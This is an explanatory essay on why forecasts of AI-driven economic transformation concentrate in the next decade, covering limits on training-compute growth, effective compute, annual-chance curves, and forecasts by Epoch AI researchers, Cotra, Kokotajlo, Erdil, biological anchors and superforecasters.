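# Why forecasts of AI-driven economic change concentrate in the next decade, and how long compute growth can last

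## What is being claimed, and the quantities behind it

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chatbot, by having a computer process an enormous quantity of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. The computing power that leading developers use for training has grown several-fold a year since the early 2010s, chiefly because they have spent more on it. No developer can keep increasing its spending at that pace for long. Many forecasters conclude that either AI will change the economy greatly within about ten years, while computing power is still growing fast, or progress will probably slow and the change may take a long time.

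The simplest version of the argument is in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people can.) The article argues that investment in computing power and research cannot keep rising at current rates much beyond 2030, so by then AI must either sustain its own progress or slow down. 80,000 Hours admits that this is a simplification. Growth would taper, and a technology that was already close in 2029 could still arrive in the early 2030s. But the wait could also be very long. According to the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in the computing power used for the main phase of training.

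The claim bundles together three statements:

1. The probability of very large economic effects within about ten years is high.
2. The computing power that goes into training cannot grow at its present rate for much longer.
3. If the effects have not come by the time that growth slows, they are less likely to come in any given later year.

Each claim can be true without the others. For example, people with very different timelines accept the limit on computing power. *AI Timelines* (2023) is a written debate among three forecasters, hosted by Habryka. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, agreed that developers could scale up quickly for a few years by buying readily available chips. After that, developers would have to speed up the whole semiconductor supply chain, which money alone probably cannot do. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would transform the world before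 the easy growth ran out. Cotra thought this plausible but expected the transformation to come later.

A high probability of AI-driven economic change in the next ten years also does not depend on the limit to compute growth. Someone who thinks present systems are nearly able to transform the economy will expect large effects soon, whether or not chip purchases level off in 2031.

The claim that the probability is lower in later years is also separable from the others. Growth in computing power could slow without lowering the yearly probability if AI systems learned to do AI research and found better methods for existing chips. The yearly probability can also fall without ever having been high. For example, a forecaster who gives 2% a year for six years and 0.5% a year afterwards expects the decline but puts only 13% on the whole decade.

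### Compute, and what makes it grow

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for ten million seconds, a little under four months, performs 10²² FLOP. Ten thousand such chips running for the same time perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

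Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In *Forecasting AI progress until 2040*, a conversation recorded in September 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, expected a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. That would be three orders of magnitude larger than the runs of the time. Training compute grew by roughly four orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023. The time each order of magnitude takes depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute quadruples every year, a tenfold increase takes twenty months. 80,000 Hours thinks a shortage of chip-making machines might limit growth to 50% a year from 2029, and at that rate the same increase would take more than five and a half years.

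Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a certain exam score takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next, algorithmic progress over that year was threefold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since some base year. A developer who uses four times the compute of the base year, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. 80,000 Hours gives these round figures for a single year's growth, and a second year at the same rate would bring effective compute to 144 times its base-year level.

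Effective compute is convenient but somewhat imprecise. Forecasters can count the operations that a cluster of chips performs, but the multiplier for better methods comes from comparing old and new methods at equal performance, and it may differ from one kind of performance to another. They use effective compute anyway because AI performance has risen fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. Some forecasts depend heavily on this relationship. For instance, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of task that AI can complete as proportional to growth in compute.

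Physical compute is the part that runs into limits of money and supply, and it breaks down into four factors. The breakdown is an identity, true by definition:

*training compute = money spent on hardware × price-performance × length of use × share of the hardware used*

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Suppose a company owns hardware that cost $1 billion and delivers 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, and uses half of it to train one model for ten million seconds. Multiplying the four numbers gives 10²⁶ FLOP, the same total as the ten thousand chips above. Growth factors also multiply, so if the company doubles the value of its hardware while price-performance rises by 30%, and nothing else changes, its training compute grows 2.6-fold. 80,000 Hours splits the historical growth of about fourfold a year into a factor of 2.5 for spending,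 1.3 for faster chips, and 1.3 for chips better adapted to AI.

Some of these factors can grow more than others. The share of a company's hardware used for a training run cannot exceed 100%. xAI trained its model Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips, Epoch AI estimates, out of a cluster of between 100,000 and 200,000. Using every chip would have multiplied the compute by at most 2.5, and xAI could have done that only once.

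The limit on how long a training run can last is less strict. Developers who start later get better chips and algorithms, and a developer whose model trains for a year has nothing new to sell in the meantime, so Sevilla and Edelman treat three to six months as reasonable. Longer runs have contributed substantially to compute growth so far. Without them, the fivefold yearly growth that Sevilla and Edelman start from drops to between 2.5-fold and threefold.

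Price-performance continues to improve at the pace of chip engineering. The remaining factor is spending, which has been the largest single contributor to compute growth so far, and most of the argument depends on it. Most of this spending is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. It takes effect after a lead time, which is the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it.

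### What counts as a large economic effect

Forecasters often call AI's potential economic effects transformative, meaning a change in growth far outside recent experience. To make this measurable, they usually pick a threshold for yearly growth in national or world output. Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year over the last seventy years. The table compares that rate with the three most common thresholds.

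| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (ordinary growth) | 35 years | 122 |
| 5% | 14 years | 163 |
| 10% | 7 years | 259 |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Some poorer countries have grown by 5% or even 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, but no large economy has ever grown by 30%. Sevilla and Edelman define explosive growth as an average of at least 30% a year over at least five consecutive years. Duration matters for the lower thresholds too, because a single fast year may just be a rebound from a recession.

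Other thresholds concern what AI can do. Habryka asked his three forecasters in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Sevilla and Edelman asked when AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person. Their threshold is more demanding because it includes the mental part of physical work and makes no exception for the hardest 1%.

Each of these questions needs its own answer. Both automation thresholds concern what AI is able to do, and firms may take years to use an ability once it exists. Tasks that people can do entirely remotely also make up only about 30% of working time in the United States, according to the Epoch AI conversation. The view put forward there is that automating all of them over a decade might raise growth to as much as 10% a year, but that 30% growth would require robots.

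A rule of thumb from the same conversation is that AI has to take over roughly another 1% of all tasks in a year to add one percentage point to that year's growth. By that rule, to lift growth from 2% to 10%, AI would have to take over another 8% of tasks each year, and the remote ones would run out in under four years. The speakers did not fully agree on the rule, so it is only a rough check, but it suggests why fast growth is much easier to reach for one year than to sustain for a decade.

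Habryka also asked his forecasters when humanity, or its descendants, will use a thousand times as much energy as now. Ege Erdil, the most cautious of the three, said that his general distrust of arguments for wild conclusions weighed more heavily on this question than on the one about remote jobs. Two forecasters who seem to be decades apart may be answering different questions, so it helps to check that first.

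### From a forecast to a curve

Forecasters draw a probability distribution, a curve that assigns a probability to each future year, because a single date leaves out most of a forecast. Sevilla and Edelman settle on 2034 or 2035 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, but one of them adds that this is the most likely year (the mode), and that the median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%, could be a decade later. That speaker puts the median after the mode because they see more ways for AI to be late than early.

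One common way to get the curve is to estimate how much effective compute the event requires, with a wide spread to allow for uncertainty, and then project when developers will have each amount. In Habryka's dialogue, Erdil gave even odds that a model of this kind captured all or most of what mattered. If it did not, he assumed the longer timescales one would expect for a technology that seems possible but that nobody has a concrete plan for building. His forecast was in effect a blend of the two curves, with a later median than that of the compute model alone.

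Front-loading means placing more probability on each of the next several years than on each later year. The annual chance, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose one forecaster sets the annual chance at 7% forever, and another sets it at 12% for five years, while compute grows fast, and at 2% after that. Both forecasters would put the probability of the event happening within ten years at about 52%.

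The steady forecaster's curve falls from 7% in the first year to a little under 4% in the tenth, and it falls only because the event may already have happened. The other forecaster's curve starts at 12%, falls to 7% in the fifth year and 1% in the sixth, and then has a long, thin tail. If ten years pass without the event, the steady forecaster gives even odds that it will happen within about ten more years, while the other gives even odds that it will happen within thirty-four.

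A constant annual chance also produces a downward slope, so the slope is little evidence for the claim about later years, which requires the annual chance itself to fall. Compute growth should slow over several years, so a realistic curve would bend gradually where the invented one drops suddenly. 80,000 Hours puts the bend at around 2028–2032, provided that AI able to contribute to AI research has not arrived by then.

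## Forecasts by researchers and survey panels

Most published forecasts give little more than a median, which isn't enough to tell whether the annual chance rises, falls or stays level. But a few forecasters have explained their dates at length, and some of them gave enough other numbers to work out how the annual chance changes over time.

### Full cognitive automation in the mid-2030s

Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman base their forecasts mainly on compute. In a September 2025 Epoch AI conversation, Edelman gave 2035 as the year when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla thought 2034 was the most likely year. Both said they had not put much work into their numbers, though Sevilla explained his reasoning.

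He starts from the training run of 10²⁹ FLOP that they both expect by 2030. They expect a model of that size to bring agents that handle simple computer tasks cheaply and reliably, AI that writes nearly all code, and original results in mathematics and physics. In the scenario they think most likely, AI does most of the work on one famous open problem by the end of the decade, with guidance from mathematicians. AI would still fail at some mental tasks, perhaps those that require keeping track of a strategic situation or acting coherently over a long time. Sevilla guesses that these would require less than another ten-thousandfold increase in compute. He settles on about a hundredfold, which he thinks might arrive by 2034.

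This argument requires compute to quadruple every year for a thousandfold increase in five years, then more than triple every year for a hundredfold increase in the next four. Edelman expected growth to slow within about two years, to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, once training runs stop getting longer. At threefold, the run of 10²⁹ FLOP would come in early 2032, and at 2.5-fold in 2033. Edelman also thinks that each further tenfold expansion takes about a year longer than the last, which would push the final hundredfold increase well past 2034. A date in the mid-2030s therefore requires compute to keep growing at close to its present pace through the years when both Edelman and Sevilla expect a slowdown, unless the remaining tasks prove easier than Sevilla guessed.

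Sevilla described two possible paths from around 2030. In one, compute growth slows radically and further progress takes a very long time. In the other, AI automates enough work to speed up the economy, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. He hesitated to say which was more likely, and Edelman thought the easy expansion might end even before 2030. In the scenario they settled on, which falls between the two, infrastructure grows more slowly after 2030, but AI keeps taking over tasks, and economic growth rises from about 2% a year to perhaps 4% by 2030 and 10% by 2035. Neither would forecast beyond about 2040.

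They built the scenario by choosing the most likely next step each time, and Sevilla called the exact story very unlikely. A sequence of likely steps is often unlikely as a whole. If five independent developments each have an 80% chance of arriving on time, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all five will. This helps explain why Sevilla's median is perhaps a decade later than his most likely year.

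### The case for waiting longer

Sevilla doubted that all his colleagues would agree with the scenario. Earlier in 2025, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, then researchers at the same institute, had recorded a conversation about how much they disagreed. They forecast a different event, which was growth in American or world output above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was about 35.

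Barnett's median for growth of 30% a year was later, at twenty years or slightly more, because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as capable as people at everything would produce growth that fast. At 75%, the probability of 30% growth reaches 50% only when the probability of such AI reaches 67%, which happens some years after his median date for the AI itself.

Despite the gap, they agreed that their probability was concentrated in the early years because of the limit on compute growth. Erdil, who had the later median, still thought a large economic change was more likely in the next five years than in any other five-year period.

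They disagreed about what those years of fast growth would buy. Barnett counted the broad abilities that AI had acquired over the previous decade: playing games such as Go, then handling ordinary language, then mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such abilities were left, he suggested, the same pace would finish the job in 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that compute had grown by nine orders of magnitude over that decade, or about three for each ability. Developers would add a little more than three by 2030, enough for perhaps one more ability, and then growth would slow. Barnett conceded the point. (Nine orders of magnitude may be generous. Growth of fivefold a year gives seven in a decade, which would make each ability somewhat cheaper.)

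Erdil also doubted that the list of missing abilities was so short. He argued that AI had several times mastered something people thought decisive, only for other weaknesses to become apparent. The weakness that worried him most was in agency, by which he meant the ability to make a plan, carry it out, and change it when something unexpected happens. In one puzzle he described, one of about sixteen numbered files contains a password and the rest are empty. The model pays a dollar for each command and is told that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random until they found it. Anthropic's model Claude took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although its training data probably included many guides to the game.

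Erdil expects everyday skills like these to be hard for AI because evolution has had so long to refine them in people. He thinks they also matter more to the economy than mathematics, since nearly every job requires them and very few people earn a living by proving theorems. He saw improvement, but no trend fast enough to extrapolate to a date, so he relied on a broad guess about how much computation evolution might have needed to produce such skills. That guess includes many late outcomes but also some early ones, and he gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade.

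Erdil said that a rapid and trustworthy trend on some measure of agency would change his mind. Forecasters now have something closer to such a trend. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length was doubling about every four months. Such fast progress on work with many steps weakens Erdil's claim that there is nothing to extrapolate. But the trend is in coding, and his examples concerned common sense in unfamiliar situations.

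Within weeks of the conversation, Erdil (2025) made a more numerical case in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which puts the median for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance of it within ten. He estimates that AI able to do all this work would earn about $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays people for jobs they could do from home. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing by a constant percentage, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Since early 2023, however, Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

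Erdil prefers a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, seven doublings take about twenty-six years, compared with seven years at a constant rate. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

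Erdil gets a similar date by comparing chips with brains. If chips keep getting cheaper on trend, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP/s, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He treats this as a natural point for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance, assuming AI at first uses computation no more efficiently than people do. Nobody knows whether that assumption is right, and if AI were ten times as efficient, the date would come years earlier.

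In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil had given a median of 30 years for much the same event, AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. His two answers were ten years apart, though he gave them within a few weeks of each other. Since one careful forecaster's answers can vary this much, a five-year difference between two people means little.

### The compute overhang

The 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted has the widest spread. The median times until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Kokotajlo and Cotra mostly discussed how much work it would take to make AI systems useful. They only briefly discussed the compute overhang, which is the scope for increasing training compute just by spending more on chips already for sale. But Habryka thought the overhang played a big role in the difference between their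 dates.

Cotra described the overhang as a matter of degree. AI companies had been training models on sums that were trivial for them and were now starting to spend much more. She expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs by then. She expected progress to slow after that, once the supply chain itself had to grow.

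Kokotajlo thought the early outcome was about twice as likely as Cotra did. Cotra pointed out that the difference between 25% and 50% is about one bit of evidence, which is easy to pick up somewhere and hard to argue about.

Habryka suggested that the overhang makes such disagreements look bigger than they are. Forecasters who think the remaining room for spending is enough will give very early dates, while those who think AI also needs faster chips or better algorithms will give much later ones, with few dates in between. For example, if compute quadruples every year for four years and then grows by 50% a year, someone who believes AI needs a hundred times more compute expects to wait a little over three years, and someone who believes it needs ten thousand times more expects to wait thirteen. These growth rates are invented, but the result is close to the real medians. Kokotajlo also said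 that his estimate of the compute required was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's.

Cotra's estimate was higher because the models of the time learned poorly from new examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She thought developers could overcome both problems with bigger models and a lot of tinkering. Kokotajlo agreed about the problems but expected AI to do much of the tinkering.

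They also differed about how to allow for the unexpected. Cotra and Erdil would multiply the time remaining, since big projects usually take longer than planned. Kokotajlo would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that they don't halve the slope of a long-running trend to allow for bad planning. His argument is reasonable for trends in compute but weaker for the step from compute to useful work, where the forecasters had no comparable trend to follow.

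Erdil agreed that there was an overhang. In the scenario he considered typical, developers would reach training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years and then run into supply limits. That range includes the 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 that Sevilla and Edelman later predicted. But Erdil expected the resulting systems to be very good at some things and bizarrely bad at others, and the AI industry to look much like the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transformative. Forecasters who expect about the same amount of compute can therefore still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy.

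All three participants would have moved towards earlier dates if they had seen an AI practise on some kinds of video game and then quickly learn a completely different kind. Such an AI would be transferring skills the way people do, which would remove much of Erdil's case for delay.

### Misses in both directions

In 2023 Erdil thought that a leading AI company might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years' time. By early 2025 OpenAI was forecasting $100 billion for 2029, and Erdil told Barnett that this no longer looked implausible. He had also thought that progress in mathematics might take about twice as long as it did. He cut his median forecast for remote work from 40 years to 30, mostly because of revenue, which he considers a more objective measure than test scores. However, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger and less impressive than he had expected.

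Cotra's misses were more mixed. Around the time of the dialogue, she was funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between fifteen minutes and a few hours, and she expected AI to master them in two or three years. In a later comment on Habryka's page, she wrote that it now looked more like one or one and a half years. She had also expected an agent that could book flights and shop well enough for her to use it, but none existed. She still shortened her timelines substantially, because she gave the test results more weight than the missing product.

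Kokotajlo expected large new models to arrive faster than they did. For the dialogue, he wrote a scenario in which AI does nearly all AI research by early 2026 and superintelligence follows later that year. He has since explained that this was a thought experiment and that his real median was about a year later. Even so, his forecast has moved later. In 2023 he expected AI to be able to replace 99% of remote jobs by 2027. By April 2026 his median for an automated coder, which is probably an easier milestone, was mid-2028.

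The automated-coder forecast is one of a series from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs with Eli Lifland and others. The project tentatively plans to revise its dates every quarter. Kokotajlo defines the milestone as the point when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the first quarter of 2026, he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also brought forward, by about a year and a half, their medians for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

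The shift comes partly from new data and partly from judgement, and the new median alone does not show how much comes from each. METR had revised its test, newer models had done well on it, and both forecasters now assumed that task length had a shorter doubling time than the 5.5 months they had used before. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete, from those that take a person three years to those that take one year, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

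### Which forecasts have a falling annual chance

Two points on a forecaster's curve are enough to roughly estimate the annual chance of the event between them. If the probability that the event has not yet happened falls from *S*₁ to *S*₂ over *n* years, the constant annual chance that produces this fall is 1 − (*S*₂/*S*₁)^(1/*n*). If Cotra gives 25% within about three and a half years and 50% within thirteen, her annual chance is about 8% for the first three and a half years and about 4% for the rest of the thirteen. The table repeats the calculation for each forecaster who gave enough numbers.

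| Forecaster | Event | Probabilities given | Annual chance, earlier | Annual chance, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, in Habryka, 2023 | AI can replace 99% of remote jobs | 25% within 3–4 years, 50% within 13 | 7–9% | about 4% |
| Erdil, in Habryka, 2023 | The same | 50% within 40 years, 67% within 75, 80% within 175 | 1.7% | 1.2%, then 0.5% |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 30% within 10 years, 50% within 20 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
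| Edelman, in Epoch AI, 2025 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050, centred on 2035 | about 8% | 14–21% |

Cotra's numbers fit the argument from compute best, because her annual chance falls by about half just when she expects the easy growth in spending to end. Erdil's 2023 numbers also fall, but over generations, which suggests general uncertainty about a hard problem more than a slowdown in the 2030s.

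Erdil's 2025 forecast implies a nearly constant annual chance of the event, provided it hasn't already happened. He gives the first decade a 30% probability and the second 20%, which is close to what a constant annual chance would produce. So when he agreed with Barnett that their probability was front-loaded, he may have been describing a decline that comes mostly from the possibility that the event has already happened. Ten-year totals could hide a peak in the first five years, which he called the most likely period, but a very large peak would require a low annual chance in the following five years.

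Edelman's numbers imply the opposite, that the annual chance rises. This calculation assumes that 2035 is her median and that 5% of the probability lies beyond each end of her range, and she may not have meant either. The annual chance still rises if the whole remaining 10% comes after 2050. A range that ends by 2050 also fits poorly with the two scenarios she and Sevilla described, because the one in which compute stalls around 2030 and progress takes a very long time should extend the range much further. Perhaps she thinks that scenario is unlikely, or perhaps, like many people asked for a 90% range, she made hers too narrow.

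Sevilla gave a most likely year and an approximate median, which support a weaker conclusion. If each year up to 2034 is likelier than the one before, the annual chance, given that the event hasn't happened yet, must also rise until then, so any decline has to start after 2034. Kokotajlo's median of four years implies a chance of about 16% a year until 2027 but doesn't determine the chance in later years.

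Of these forecasts, only Cotra's clearly has the shape that the compute argument predicts. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because nobody was asked for annual probabilities and the numbers are rough. But it does mean that early medians don't support the claim about later years.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Forecasts across the field differ far more than those in any of these pairs. Erdil notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a hundred. A median of 20 years seems cautious to AI researchers but aggressive to almost everyone else.

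Economists' estimates of AI's effect on output can be just as far from those of the forecasters. In their conversation, Erdil and Barnett discussed a 2024 paper in which Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by roughly half a percent in total over ten years. Erdil, the more cautious of the two, expected about 5% by 2030, ten times as much in half the time. He thought Acemoglu had assumed that current AI's abilities would improve only slightly. He said a similar forecast made ten years earlier would have missed language models altogether.

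The forecasters above chose to spend hundreds of hours on the question, and Habryka invited three of them because they disagreed, so they are not a random sample. Polls of AI scientists reach many more people. Kokotajlo considered these polls in 2020 when he was looking for a method, but he put only a little weight on them and preferred models based on compute. That choice is reasonable for someone with a detailed model of his own, but a poll may pick up doubts from people who find the whole approach unconvincing, and those people rarely build compute models or record conversations about them.

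The forecasters also share so much information that agreement between two of them is only slightly stronger evidence than one forecast alone. Cotra wrote in her later comment that she now defers heavily on dates to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She trusts employees of AI companies less, partly because some of them had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. Kokotajlo gives a little weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research even sooner than he does. Sevilla and Edelman work at the same institute and start from the same data on compute.

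## Why fast compute growth concentrates the probability in the near term

Forecasters who expect the probability to peak early rely on much the same argument. It starts from uncertainty about how much effective compute it takes to train AI that could transform the economy. Their estimates span many orders of magnitude.

Developers move up this scale every year, and the event becomes possible when they reach the required amount. Each order of magnitude they cross has some chance of containing it. They cross more of the scale in a year of fast growth than in a year of slow growth, so a fast year is more likely to be the one in which they get there. When growth slows, each year gets less probability, even if nobody has changed their mind about how hard the problem is. For any one year:

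*probability = orders of magnitude covered that year × probability per order of magnitude*

Limits on money and supply reduce the first factor. The second depends on how a forecaster spreads their uncertainty along the scale and is much harder to check.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster spreads probability for the compute requirement evenly over 12 orders of magnitude, starting from the effective compute of today's largest training runs. Each order of magnitude then holds 8.3% of the probability. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress multiplies its effect by three, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or about 1.18 orders of magnitude. Each year of growth at that rate covers about 9.8% of the probability.

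After four years, growth in training compute falls to 1.4-fold a year. If algorithmic progress stays at threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year and each year covers 5.2%. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth (measured in orders of magnitude), it falls to about 1.26-fold a year, and each year covers only 2%.

| | Algorithmic progress holds | Algorithmic progress slows too |
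|---|---|---|
| Share of the probability in each of years 1–4 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Share in each of years 5–10 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Total within ten years | 70% | 51% |
| Annual chance in year 4 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Annual chance in year 5 | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Annual chance in year 10 | 14.9% | 4.1% |

Seen from today, each of the first four years has a 9.8% share of the probability. If the requirement has not been met in the first three years, 70.6% of the probability remains, so the chance of meeting it in year four is 9.8% out of 70.6%, or 13.9%. The annual chance rises over the four years because each compute level that proves too low leaves fewer levels where the requirement could be.

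Whether the event is less likely in any given later year depends on whether algorithmic progress also slows. If algorithmic progress holds, the annual chance falls in year five but recovers, and by year ten it is higher than before compute growth slowed. If algorithmic progress slows too, the annual chance stays below its year-four level until year 28. So even if most of the probability lies in the next few years, the annual chance may not stay low afterwards.

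### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020) made the fullest early version of the argument in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. She estimated a probability distribution for the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then how much compute developers would be able to use in each later year. The probability that they have enough by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount they can use that year. The model has four inputs: the compute requirement, the price of hardware, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress.

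Most of her work went into the requirement. Since there was no transformative AI to measure, she used biology as a guide. Her main hypotheses assume a neural network that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She used existing models to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need. The requirement is then:

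*training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples*

The middle factor, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a company may wait months. Lengthening the horizon from one minute to one year multiplies the whole requirement by more than 500,000. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, and her median requirement for these hypotheses ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

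The table lists all her hypotheses with the probability she gave each.

| Hypothesis | What training would take | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
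| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as animal brains have performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis | 10% |

Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution hypothesis underestimated the computation needed to train it. She thought such an underestimate unlikely, because AI had already made good progress on abilities such as recognising objects with far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than she estimated animal brains performed in every second of evolution.

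She also set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero, reasoning that if AlphaStar's compute had been enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, she reduced the probability by progressively smaller amounts. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one. The same adjustment makes the annual chance rise in the worked example.

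### What superforecasters changed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events in many fields) answered questions close to some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into Cotra's model and leaves her compute requirement unchanged, because the tournament had not asked about it.

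| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability of enough compute by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
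| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Spending accounted for the biggest difference between Cotra's forecasts and the superforecasters'. Cotra worked backwards from how much a company would pay for transformative AI, while many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to the current cost. They disagreed less about algorithmic progress than it seems. The superforecasters predicted faster progress, but the tournament asked only about image recognition, where Cotra also expected faster gains.

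With the superforecasters' inputs, the median moves from 2050 to about 2090. Counting from 2020, Cotra's results imply an average annual chance of about 0.8% until 2030, 2.6% from 2030 to 2050, and 1.8% for the rest of the century. Even in her version, then, the chance peaks after the 2020s, somewhere between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' inputs give 0.3%, 1.0% and 1.4% for the same periods. These averages rise throughout, though they could hide a short peak. The same model with the same requirement can therefore produce a falling or a rising annual chance, depending on whether there is a burst of growth that later ends.

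The superforecasters themselves were much more sceptical than this calculation suggests. They gave a 3.75% probability to world output growing by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, while the model implies a probability of about 35% that there will be enough compute by then. These are different events, and some superforecasters may have doubted that capable AI would produce such growth. But they gave only a 13% probability to AGI by 2070, so they probably also doubted Cotra's compute requirement or the model as a whole.

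Growth has since been faster than either side expected. By 2023 the most expensive training run had cost more than the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a comparison by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was about 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which they had assumed would be about 1.3-fold a year but was threefold. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

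When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that the choice of biological anchor hardly affects the date, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This is reassuring about the median, but how much probability a few years of fast growth can cover depends on the whole spread, and nobody has been able to test Cotra's spread yet.

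### "This decade or bust"

Later writers mostly dropped the biology and kept the argument about growth. In his 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd applies it to researchers as well as chips. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady algorithmic progress requires an ever larger research workforce, and companies will eventually run out of people to hire. On Todd's account, AI has to earn enough to pay for its next round of training before that becomes unaffordable, and it has to become useful in AI research before the supply of human researchers runs out.

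Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, in an addendum to the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it was a fallacy to put so much probability on his own decade. He changed his mind after deciding that he was uncertain about orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than years. He estimated that developers would cover about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best.

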